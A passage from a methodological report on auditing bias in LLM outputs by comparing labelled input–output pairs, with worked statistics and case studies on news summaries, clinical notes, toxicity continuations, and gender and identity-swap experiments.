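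Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when AI judges marked two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge's r − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, correcting both models with the same error rates led to a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler compared two models rather than inputs and outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. A low r − f is also a problem on its own, because the correction divides by it and so magnifies any error in the estimates.

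### Differences in length

A longer text is more likely to contain something biased. Suppose 2% of sentences in a newspaper are biased, scattered at random, and a document counts as biased if it contains at least one. A 40-sentence article then has a 55% chance of being biased (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and a summary that copies five of its sentences at random has a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵). The summariser would appear to remove bias from more than 80% of biased articles, even though it selects sentences without regard to bias.

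Readers of those summaries do see fewer biased sentences, but the auditor can't tell from the removals alone how the model treats bias. The auditor can test this by comparing the model with a program that copies random sentences from the article until it reaches the same length, or by labeling sentences and comparing the proportion that are biased in the article and in the summary. Xia and colleagues controlled for article length in their statistical models, which accounts for some articles being longer than others, but not for every summary being shorter than its article.

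Labellers are also more likely to wrongly flag longer texts. A labeller who wrongly flags one neutral sentence in 200 will wrongly flag 18% of neutral 40-sentence articles but only 2.5% of neutral five-sentence summaries.

### Disagreement among labellers

Labellers can agree fairly well and still produce false additions. Two people with the error rates in the second example would agree on 88% of texts, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). That is not far below the 0.8 that Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention as a possible threshold, yet labellers with these error rates still produced 60 false additions in 1,000 pairs.

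Using the majority label of three such people would cut the 60 to about 13, provided that they make their mistakes independently, which people with similar politics may not do. For articles about US politics, *NeuS* (2022) describes recruiting only people who were not US nationals and who considered themselves unbiased towards the US parties. But outsiders may miss coded language that an American would recognise.

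Labelers sometimes disagree about the criteria rather than through inattention, and a majority vote hides this. It is more informative to report how many texts were disputed and to calculate the addition rate twice, counting the disputed texts first as biased and then as neutral. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the criteria need more work.

### Models as labellers

AI models can label thousands of pairs cheaply, and many auditors now use them. Choosing a model also means choosing what *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) calls "a particular error profile", and auditors who use different models can reach different conclusions from the same texts.

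Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, had four models label 2,459 YouTube comments using several prompts. When judging whether a comment was rational, most combinations of model and prompt matched human labels on about 85% of comments. But for 16 of the 20 combinations, the overall share of comments labelled rational differed significantly from the human labellers' share. The models also agreed with one another more than with the humans, which suggests that they shared some errors that a majority vote among models would not remove. A higher score on F1, a standard measure of labelling accuracy, did not reliably mean less bias, and for rationality the higher-scoring combinations were further from the human result.

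Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the problem probably remains. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the model labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For some models, the risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 65% on tasks that involved classifying ideology or framing, which are close to what a bias audit measures. They could reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects by trying a few models and rewordings of the prompt. An auditor should therefore settle on the model and the prompt before seeing any results.

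Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone gave better protection against false positives than 100,000 model labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the model's sensitivity and its rate of false flags from texts labelled by both people and the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for correcting for the model's errors. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, such corrections controlled false positives but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

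Knowing why a model mislabels a text also helps. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) presents a method for separating errors that people also make, because the task is ambiguous, from errors specific to the model. Clearer criteria may fix errors caused by ambiguity, but model-specific errors call for a different model or prompt. Using the audited model to label its own outputs is a poor idea in any case, because researchers have found that model judges favour their own family of models, as Haverals and Martin note.

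### Testing the measuring tool for group bias

A labeller, human or machine, may treat identical statements about different groups differently. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of neutral texts about women and 2% of neutral texts about men. If all the inputs are neutral and the model changes nothing, the audit will show an addition rate of 5% for women and 2% for men, which will look like sexism in the model.

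To check the labeling tool for gender bias, the auditor can take a set of texts, change only the names, pronouns and other words that show gender, and label both versions. A fair tool should give both versions the same label, apart from random noise. McNemar's test can show whether the differences lean in one direction. The long-term care study mentioned earlier rejected a sentiment tool after a check like this.

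Passing this test isn't enough, because some insults apply mostly to one group and have no natural counterpart to swap in. The auditor should also estimate r and f separately for texts about each group. A single correction for everyone would have been wrong for both men and women in the employment survey, where Poterba and Summers estimated that interviewers recorded 7% of unemployed men aged 25 to 59 as outside the labour force, but 17% of unemployed women of the same age.

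### Recording omissions

Labelling biased passages cannot detect bias in the choice of content. If an article gives 20 points for a policy and 20 against, and the summary includes six of the points for and two of the points against, all in neutral words, the steps above would find no bias.

To catch this, the auditor lists the main points of the input, notes which side each one favours, and marks whether the output includes it. Here the summary covers 30% of the points in favour and 10% of those against. A gap that size could easily be chance in one summary, but not across hundreds. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) describes a version in which graders count the major points covered and omitted and score coverage from 1 to 5. They score faithfulness separately, since a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out most of the argument.

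Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise caution with the word "omission" because it describes what the system did, which an auditor can't determine from the output alone. "In the input, not in the output" is a safer label. Pairs in which bias was removed need the same care. If a nurse wrote that a difficult patient had refused two scans, a summary that drops "difficult" but keeps the refusals has reworded the note, while one that drops both has also lost medical information. The auditor should count these cases separately.

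## What labelled pairs show in news, clinical notes and prompted text

Audits that label inputs and outputs as pairs have mostly found that models tone down bias in their sources more often than they add bias. The additions still matter, and published averages can make them look rarer than they are.

### Political slant in news summaries

Xia and colleagues published their audit of browser summaries in July 2026. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026, a script opened the articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and prompted each browser's built-in assistant for a summary, in a new conversation each time. The final sample has 13,777 articles with a valid summary from all three browsers. It does not include Breitbart or ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites whose pages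 the browsers consistently declined to summarise.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rated the slant of every article and every summary. The prompt was the same for both and told the model to ignore opinions that the author only quoted. As a check, two people labelled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries. The model agreed with one of them on 80% of these texts, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (79%). This is fairly reassuring, but the sample is small. The 80% also combines articles and summaries, so it doesn't show whether the model misses slant more often in one than in the other.

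On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and the paper's headline figure of 30.8% is the mean of the two. The paper gives a headline figure of 2.6% for neutral articles whose summaries became slanted, but it also reports that 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries, which leaves 5.3% that did not.

The 2.6% is probably the average of the rates at which summaries moved left and moved right. Averaging makes sense for the softened articles, because left-leaning and right-leaning articles are separate groups. But the leftward and rightward additions come from the same neutral articles, so the addition rate is their sum, 5.3%.

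The published counts are enough to work out the table of pairs, averaged over the three browsers:

| | Summary slanted | Summary neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article slanted | 3,901 | 1,495 | 5,396 |
| Article neutral | 444 | 7,937 | 8,381 |
| Total | 4,345 | 9,432 | 13,777 |

The browsers removed the slant from 28% of slanted articles. The 30.8% figure is higher because it includes articles that went from strongly to moderately slanted. About one in ten slanted summaries had a neutral source. Labelling errors probably inflate the counts of both removals and additions, but they would not easily explain why there were more than three times as many removals.

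The three browsers behaved differently. Slanted texts made up 39% of the articles, 25% of Edge's summaries and 37% of Comet's. Comet toned down 19% of the right-leaning articles, yet 2,469 of its summaries leaned right, compared with 2,477 of the articles, so it must have added a rightward slant about as often as it removed one.

The results also varied by topic. Neutral articles about gender and diversity received left-leaning summaries in 14% of cases and right-leaning ones in 3%. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. On guns and the Middle East, the browsers softened left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. The choice of topics may help to explain the earlier finding in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) of a consistent pro-Democratic tendency in several models' summaries of 20,344 articles. Those articles were all about abortion, guns, healthcare,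 immigration or LGBTQ+ rights, and the browsers also tended to shift left on abortion, immigration and gender.

Summaries of neutral articles also tended to lean towards the publisher's politics. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the outlet may influence the browsers, or that the articles may really differ between outlets. The labeller may also have missed a mild slant in some articles but detected it in their summaries, which would happen more often with outlets that publish more slanted articles.

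### Praise and criticism of the two parties

GPT-5.2 also rated each text as positive, neutral or negative towards each party. The table shows how often an article with a given stance received a more neutral summary.

| Stance of the article | Articles | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
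| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

All three browsers softened praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them, but softened praise and criticism of Democrats at nearly equal rates. Xia and colleagues argue that at least part of this apparent bias against Republicans comes from how the articles were written.

They read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise of either party usually came from positive framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily drop. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so a summary that left it out would have little left to report. This explains why summaries might lose praise more readily than criticism, but not why the gap was so much larger for Republicans. To explain that, they point out that anti-Republican articles tended to focus entirely on the criticism,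 whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. Across the full sample, 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

The explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from 20 articles. A direct test would repeat the comparison using only articles that take a side on one party and are neutral about the other.

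Differences in the articles can't explain the differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same ones. Edge softened 53% of the pro-Republican articles and Comet 31%. Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may tone down pro-Republican content more strongly.

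### Fear, anger and tone

The audit covered emotional tone as well as politics. GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear, and a separate classifier labelled negative language.

| | Softened, where the article had it | Added, where the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Additions were generally few, except for fear. Comet's rates of softening and adding fear were almost equal (17% and 14%), while Edge softened 27% and added 6%. The summaries still contained less fear overall because 78% of the original articles expressed some. In an average browser, about 2,270 articles lost some fear and 360 gained it.

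Xia and colleagues examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did, to find out how the fear got in. Most often the summaries had condensed a criticism or threat and dropped the hedging around it. One article covered a promised government payment in 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic, while its summaries opened by saying the payment was almost certainly not coming. Another article began with the news that a fire was under control and then described how it had started, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

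In cases like these, the facts come from the article, so a hallucination check would find nothing wrong. The fear is still generation-driven, because it comes from how the model selects, words and orders the content.

The 11.7% is less certain than the other figures. Fear was the hardest quality to label, with 74% agreement between the model and a person. Each article's label is also used in three pairs, so if the labeller missed the fear in an article, all three summaries could wrongly appear to add it. Selecting articles where all three summaries appear to add fear would tend to pick out these mistakes.

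In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. They measured changes of tone by having a fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, the plain average of eight rates that range from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on reviews.

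Labels can change in either direction. When GPT-3.5 summarised interviews, 8.6% of pairs went from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. Comparing overall rates would have shown negative texts falling by less than three percentage points, even though the model had changed the tone of a quarter of the interviews. On reviews, every model's most common change was from positive to neutral.

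One of their examples also shows that the measured change in sentiment depends on how the input is labelled. A customer praises a tablet's price and apps, complains about the storage, battery and speakers, and says they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary leaves out some of the praise, but many readers would have labelled the review negative too.

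Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and most had side effects. When Llama 3 8B was told not to alter the sentiment or leave out any part of the text, it changed the tone of interviews less often (21.0%, down from 21.9%) but changed the tone of reviews more often (15.2%, up from 14.5%). The instruction also raised, from 7.0% to 22.9%, the share of review summaries that resembled the first third of the source much more than the middle third.

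### Summaries of life stories

A model that makes a tablet review gloomier is biased, in the sense used here, only if it changes the tone more for some groups of people than for others. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in interviews with 154 Americans who described their lives as chapters of a book. Three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) summarised each interview five times.

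For wording that conveys emotions and other psychological states, they scored the interviews and summaries with the same tools, mostly word lists. If s is the interview's score and m is the average score of its summaries, the relative change is:

change = 2 × (m − s) / (|m| + |s|)

They then compared the average change for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Subtracting s accounts for differences in the stories people tell. White men's stories became more positive when summarised and showed the greatest relative increases in language associated with competence. All three models increased the warmth of Black men's stories. The differences were often small. The tools may also suit some people's way of speaking better than others', which would distort the interview scores more than the summary scores.

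Some individual errors were serious. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". Another summary described a man's entire life as having revolved around addiction and left out his early success at school.

Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories, and more gender stereotypes about men than about women. With only eight interviews, the results could easily depend on which people were chosen.

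The models also listed the main values in each story, but these were harder to check against the source because nobody had labelled the values in the interviews. The models listed "faith" more often for Black interviewees, but this may be accurate, since 71% of the Black participants described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26% of the white participants. Subbiah and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt stating the interviewee's race and gender, and compared the results with summaries of the same interview generated without that sentence.

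All three models then listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. The interviews had not changed, so the added sentence is the likely cause. Other effects appeared in only one model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. Testing 20 values for four groups in three models makes 240 comparisons, and about 12 of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The result that recurred in all three models is therefore more convincing than those that appeared in only one.

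This experiment shows that the models respond to a stated identity, but not how much they had already inferred from the interview or how much those inferences affected the original summaries.

### Clinical notes before and after editing

In many clinics, ambient documentation tools record a patient's visit and draft the notes, which the clinician corrects and signs before they enter the record. Zhou and colleagues compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the signed versions. The notes came from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, between late 2023 and mid-2025. A program searched both versions for the 251 stigmatising terms mentioned earlier.

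| | Signed version has a listed term | Signed version has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft has a listed term | 11,836 | 2,371 | 14,207 |
| Draft has none | 4,074 | 48,016 | 52,090 |
| Total | 15,910 | 50,387 | 66,297 |

Here the draft is the input, and the clinician takes the place of the model. The share of sections with a listed term rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the signed notes. Clinicians removed the terms from 17% of the sections that had them and added terms to 8% of those that did not. Additions outnumbered removals because far more sections started without terms. About a quarter of the signed sections with a listed term had none in the draft.

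Unlike human or AI judgement, a word search always gives the same word the same label, so a sentence that the clinician left alone can't appear to have changed. The additions in the table are therefore words that were actually added, though they don't necessarily add stigma.

The two words that clinicians added most often, "states" and "apparently", made up 28% of the 7,253 added mentions. Both can cast doubt on what a patient says, but "patient states" is also a stock phrase in medical notes. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited drafts to make them look professional and not read like a transcript. This may explain some of the added terms.

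Other changes are harder to explain as house style. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. "Unreliable", "nonadherence" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives a confused or incomplete account) were among the 30 terms they added most often, but not among the 30 they removed most often. "Drunk" and "unpleasant" were the other way round. Zhou and colleagues suggest that clinicians were removing blunt descriptions of personality and adding subtler judgements of behaviour.

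Labelling whole sections hides some of the editing. Clinicians removed at least one listed term from 3,307 sections, but 936 of these still contained a listed term when signed. The study also excluded about a third of the original 98,331 pairs because the signed version was empty. If clinicians threw out some of those drafts because of their wording, the table undercounts removals.

The study shows that human editing also adds listed terms, but it can't show where the terms in the drafts came from, because nobody labelled the conversations. A patient may have said "I used to be an alcoholic", or the model may have turned "I'd like to think about it" into "reluctant". The clinicians' additions are hard to interpret for the same reason. A clinician who writes "refused" may be judging the patient or restoring an event that the draft left out. Zhou and colleagues propose tracing terms from the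 audio and transcript to the draft and the signed note. We would also need a comparison with notes written without AI to tell whether the tools lead to more or fewer stigmatising records.

### Toxic prompts and their continuations

Some of the earliest paired measurements come from tests in which a model continues a text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each one in half and had five models continue the first half. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored the prompts and the continuations for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. The score is an estimated probability, and a text counted as toxic at 0.5 or above.

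Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones, so it could add toxicity that the prompt did not contain. A user who read only one continuation would see toxicity less often than these percentages suggest. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication with GPT-2, found that 4.2% of single continuations were toxic. If every continuation carried that risk independently, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

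The scoring tool was also less reliable for outputs than for inputs. Its scores correlated with the researchers' judgements at 0.83 for human-written text, but only 0.65 for text by GPT-2.

In the original sentences, the toxicity of the two halves had a correlation of −0.08, so people who began a sentence offensively did not usually end it that way. But Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences, and a sentence can be toxic because of either half. Their sample therefore contains many sentences with only one toxic half, which lowers the correlation. The low figure may not mean that the models carried toxicity forward more than human writers do.

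*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 62 models and 17 languages. Across all of them, the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation was 0.49. It was highest (0.65) for base models, which have only learned to predict text, compared with 0.44 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.49 for those trained on preferences between answers. For highly toxic prompts, the correlation in these last two groups fell to 0.18 and 0.16, so their continuations were much less likely to match a very offensive prompt.

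A correlation shows whether more toxic prompts tend to have more toxic continuations, but not whether the model raises or lowers toxicity. The correlation would be 1 if the model halved the toxicity of every prompt, or if it raised every score by the same amount. The scoring tool can also create a correlation. Jain and colleagues note that Perspective API is biased against some languages, such as German. If it scores all German text too high, German prompts and their continuations will both look more toxic, which raises the correlation across languages even if the prompt's toxicity has no effect on the continuation's.

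Later models show a similar difference between base and instruction-tuned versions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B often answered offensive prompts with toxic text, with toxicity probabilities that sometimes exceeded 98%. The instruction-tuned versions did this much less often but still produced some toxic text. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the largest current ones.

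Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements with the same tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Auditors who score continuations with a new tool will also have to rescore the prompts with it.

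### Why a pair does not show the cause

In the browser audit, 72% of slanted articles had slanted summaries, compared with 5% of neutral articles. The difference of 67 percentage points is the effect of the article's slant only if slanted and neutral articles are otherwise alike, and they may differ in topic, style and the events they describe.

Topic alone could account for part of the difference. The browsers slanted their summaries of neutral articles on gender and diversity 17% of the time, about three times the overall rate. They would therefore probably have slanted some of the summaries in the pairs labelled "carried over" even if the articles had been neutral.

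Comparing the browsers gives better evidence of cause because all three received the same articles. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and Comet 19%, and that difference must come from the browsers. But, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, the audit cannot determine whether the model, its hidden instructions or another part of the product is responsible. To measure the effect of slant, they would have had to give the same browser two versions of an article with the same facts but different slants.

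## Experiments that change only the person's identity in the input

An auditor who can run the model can test it with an identity swap, a pair of inputs that differ only in a person's gender, race or other group membership. If the outputs differ consistently, the rest of the input can't be the reason, because it is the same in both. A title such as "Mrs" contains no judgement of the person, so the difference must come from how the model responds to it.

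### The fairness condition

The usual standard is counterfactual fairness. As Sam Rickman explains in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), a model is fair to a person in this sense if its output would be the same in a world where only the person's group was different. In symbols:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every output y and every other group a′

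Here A is the person's group, X is everything else about the person, and Ŷ is the model's output. The arrow means the auditor sets the group to that value and changes nothing else.

Researchers wrote this condition for outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. It compares probabilities instead of single outputs because two summaries of the same note will often differ by chance. Every summariser would still fail if the condition were applied literally, because "she" is more likely in a summary about a woman. Auditors therefore choose a feature of the text, such as whether it mentions a diagnosis, and check whether it is equally common in summaries of both versions of the note. The result can depend on which feature they choose.

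### Making pairs that match

Replacing words by rule is difficult because the correct replacement depends on context. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and the "white" in "White House" does not describe a person. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that uses the neighbouring words to choose between "him" and "his", and leaves quotations and fixed phrases unchanged. A language model can handle names and more complicated rewriting, but it may also make unintended changes.

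Rickman used a language model to swap the gender in social workers' descriptions of older people receiving care in London, and took precautions against other changes to the text. Meta's Llama 3 first copied each description, correcting the spelling and punctuation, and then swapped the gender in the corrected copy. Without the first step, only the swapped version would have had clean spelling. A program then counted the sentences in each version and the words in each sentence, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman", and Rickman discarded any pair whose counts differed. This left 617 pairs. The check would miss a word replaced by a one-word synonym, since the count would stay the same.

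### Separating a difference from noise

Suppose a model mentions a patient's depression in 70% of its summaries, whatever the patient's gender. If an auditor generates one summary from the male version of each record and one from the female version, about 42% of the pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) will differ in whether they mention depression, even though gender has no effect on the model's rate. In about half of those pairs only the man's summary will mention depression, and in the other half only the woman's will.

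If the model mentions depression in 70% of summaries about men and 65% of summaries about women, the share of pairs that disagree (the flip rate) rises only to 44%. The direction of the flips is more informative, because only the man's summary mentions depression in 24.5% of pairs, while only the woman's does in 19.5%.

With one summary per version, 617 pairs would give a z-score of about 1.9 for that gap, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Ten summaries per version would raise it to about 5.9, assuming every record behaves alike. Repeated runs on the same version also show how often the output changes when the input does not, which the auditor needs to know to interpret a flip rate.

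Some researchers reduce the noise by using the same seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, for both versions. This helps less with long texts, because once the two outputs differ by a single word, the model continues each one from different text.

### News articles with changed names

Steen and Markert used identity swaps because their simulation had shown that topic and gender are entangled in ordinary news. They took 683 newswire articles in which annotators had already marked every mention of each person. They changed first names, pronouns and titles but kept surnames.

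Each article became 20 inputs with different gender assignments, or 13,660 in total. In one set of this size, half the people in every article were men and half were women, so the two groups competed for space in the summary. In a second set, everyone in an input had the same gender. Seven models summarised the inputs: four built for summarisation (versions of BART and Pegasus) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

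The inclusion score measures whether gender affects a person's chance of appearing in the summary. If p₁ is that chance for the group mentioned more often and p₂ is the chance for the other group, then:

inclusion score = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − 1

The seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A score of 0.04 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 51% chance of being mentioned. No confidence interval went above 0.11, which is about the difference between 50% and 53%, so a large effect in this collection is unlikely.

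A test that finds no bias may be too insensitive to detect it. To check, Steen and Markert added a sentence to the prompt telling the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to focus on the women in the text. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, equivalent to 50% against 63%. They also warn that news summarisers can rely on simple rules such as copying the opening of the article, which gives gender little chance to affect the summary. Their result may not hold where it is harder to choose what to include.

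By contrast, most of the people the models invented were men (between 81% and 94% of those whose gender could be identified, depending on the model). The name swap explains some of this. If an article about Mikhail Gorbachev is changed to call him Mary Gorbachev, a model may restore "Mikhail", which counts as inventing a man. But when Steen and Markert changed the surnames too, the skew remained much the same. The purpose-built summarisers also credited articles to journalists who had not written them, mostly male contributors to CNN or the BBC.

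A third measure, distinguishability, tests whether the summaries reveal the gender of the people in the input by anything other than names and pronouns. A program replaces those with neutral markers. It then guesses the gender by checking whether a summary is more similar to summaries of the male or the female versions of the same article:

distinguishability = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1

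Random guessing would score zero. The BART models scored 0.21 to 0.24, which means the program guessed correctly about 61% of the time. The Llama 2 models scored 0.04 to 0.09.

Such a difference is not necessarily harmful, so Steen and Markert read the summaries that were easiest to tell apart. The BART model trained on BBC articles wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, usually about an appointment to a powerful position. It wrote "first man" once and never wrote "first male". This pattern makes women in power seem unusual, though 23 cases among thousands of summaries would barely change an average.

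### Care records

Rickman summarised the 617 pairs with Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two models from 2019 (BART and T5). Each model wrote summaries at six maximum lengths, for a total of 29,616 across the four models.

Before scoring the tone of the summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment tools on the original pairs and dropped one that scored the male and female versions differently. The remaining two both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so they were hardly measuring the same thing. Word counts are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the summaries used words from four lists.

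| Type of word | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma used 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men, although the notes were otherwise the same. It also described men more bluntly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. One man had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The summary of the female version described these as "subsequent health complications".

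The more positive tone for women could harm them. Councils allocate care by need, and a reader of Gemma's summaries might conclude that the women needed less care.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma was leaving out women's conditions or inventing men's. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the notes. The differences must therefore come mostly from content selection. Steen and Markert, by contrast, found little bias in selection and more in hallucination. The two studies used different models and different kinds of text. A care record lists many needs of similar importance, so the summariser has more to choose between than with a news story.

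The evidence is stronger for single words than for the lists. The test on the lists treats every word as independent, although each record produced many summaries. For single words, Rickman also required a significant result in a regression that allowed for differences between records. About 400 synthetic case notes gave similar results for Gemma and Llama 3.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to harm in a single case. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. But one of the summaries of a woman's case said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", while the summary of the male version had no such sentence. A care worker who read that sentence might well treat her differently.

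Other developers have since adopted the method. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that swaps the patient's gender so that AI judges can compare the resulting hospital discharge summaries.

### Biographies written from data tables

If a model's biographies of men are more positive than its biographies of women, the cause could be gender or the other facts that tend to go with it, such as occupation. In *Born Differently Makes a Difference*, Fang, Dinesh and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Flan-T5, to write biographies from tables of facts and tested it on 2,237 tables about fictional people. To separate the two possible causes, they changed only the gender entry, which produced, for example, biographies of women based on facts from men's tables.

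When the facts stayed the same and the gender changed, the tone did not differ significantly, but biographies labelled male matched the table less closely than those labelled female. When the gender stayed the same and the facts came from men's tables instead of women's, both tone and accuracy changed. The facts associated with gender therefore affected the tone more clearly than gender itself did.

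The model may have added some of that difference in tone. It might write more warmly about engineers than about nurses, which would favour men even if the gender entry had no effect. A gender swap can't detect this because it keeps the occupation fixed.

The study also shows why auditors should check that the model's output reflects the swap. When Fang and colleagues changed a person's nationality, only 46% of the biographies mentioned the new nationality or country, compared with 80% for the original nationality. Finding no difference proves little if the model ignores the change, so the researchers restricted their analysis to nationalities that the model mentioned more than 75% of the time.

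Deleting the gender entry did not make the text neutral either. The model still used male pronouns for 96% of the men and female pronouns for 51% of the women.

### Replacing Trump with Biden

An auditor can also replace one real person with another. For *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) collected 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each name with the other, or with Barack Obama or George W. Bush, and compared the summaries from four models.

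The three models that write new sentences, rather than copying them from the article, tended to name Trump less often than the other presidents when summarizing the same articles. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump. The summaries differed most when the article focused on the politician. Zhou and Tan report the direction and statistical significance of these effects, but not their size, in the paper itself. With so many articles, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

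It is hard to say which of these differences are faults. Most of the models associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. That is an error, and it probably arose because the models had learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015. The uneven use of "administration" is less clearly a fault, because journalists may have written about the two presidencies differently. Zhou and Tan leave open what an ideal summariser would do, but they reject the interpretation that the summaries are anti-Trump.

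### How often outputs change anyway

The summarisers in these experiments are all old now; the newest dates from 2024. Several of the larger tests from 2026 measure decisions instead of prose, but they account more carefully for run-to-run variation, which also affects summaries.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-point scale. They used 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They also ran both versions with the name, age and gender removed. They meant this to reduce bias, but it also provides a baseline, because the two texts should then be identical and any difference in their ratings should be noise.

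| Model | Flip rate after the swap | Flip rate with identity removed | Flips against women per flip against men, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

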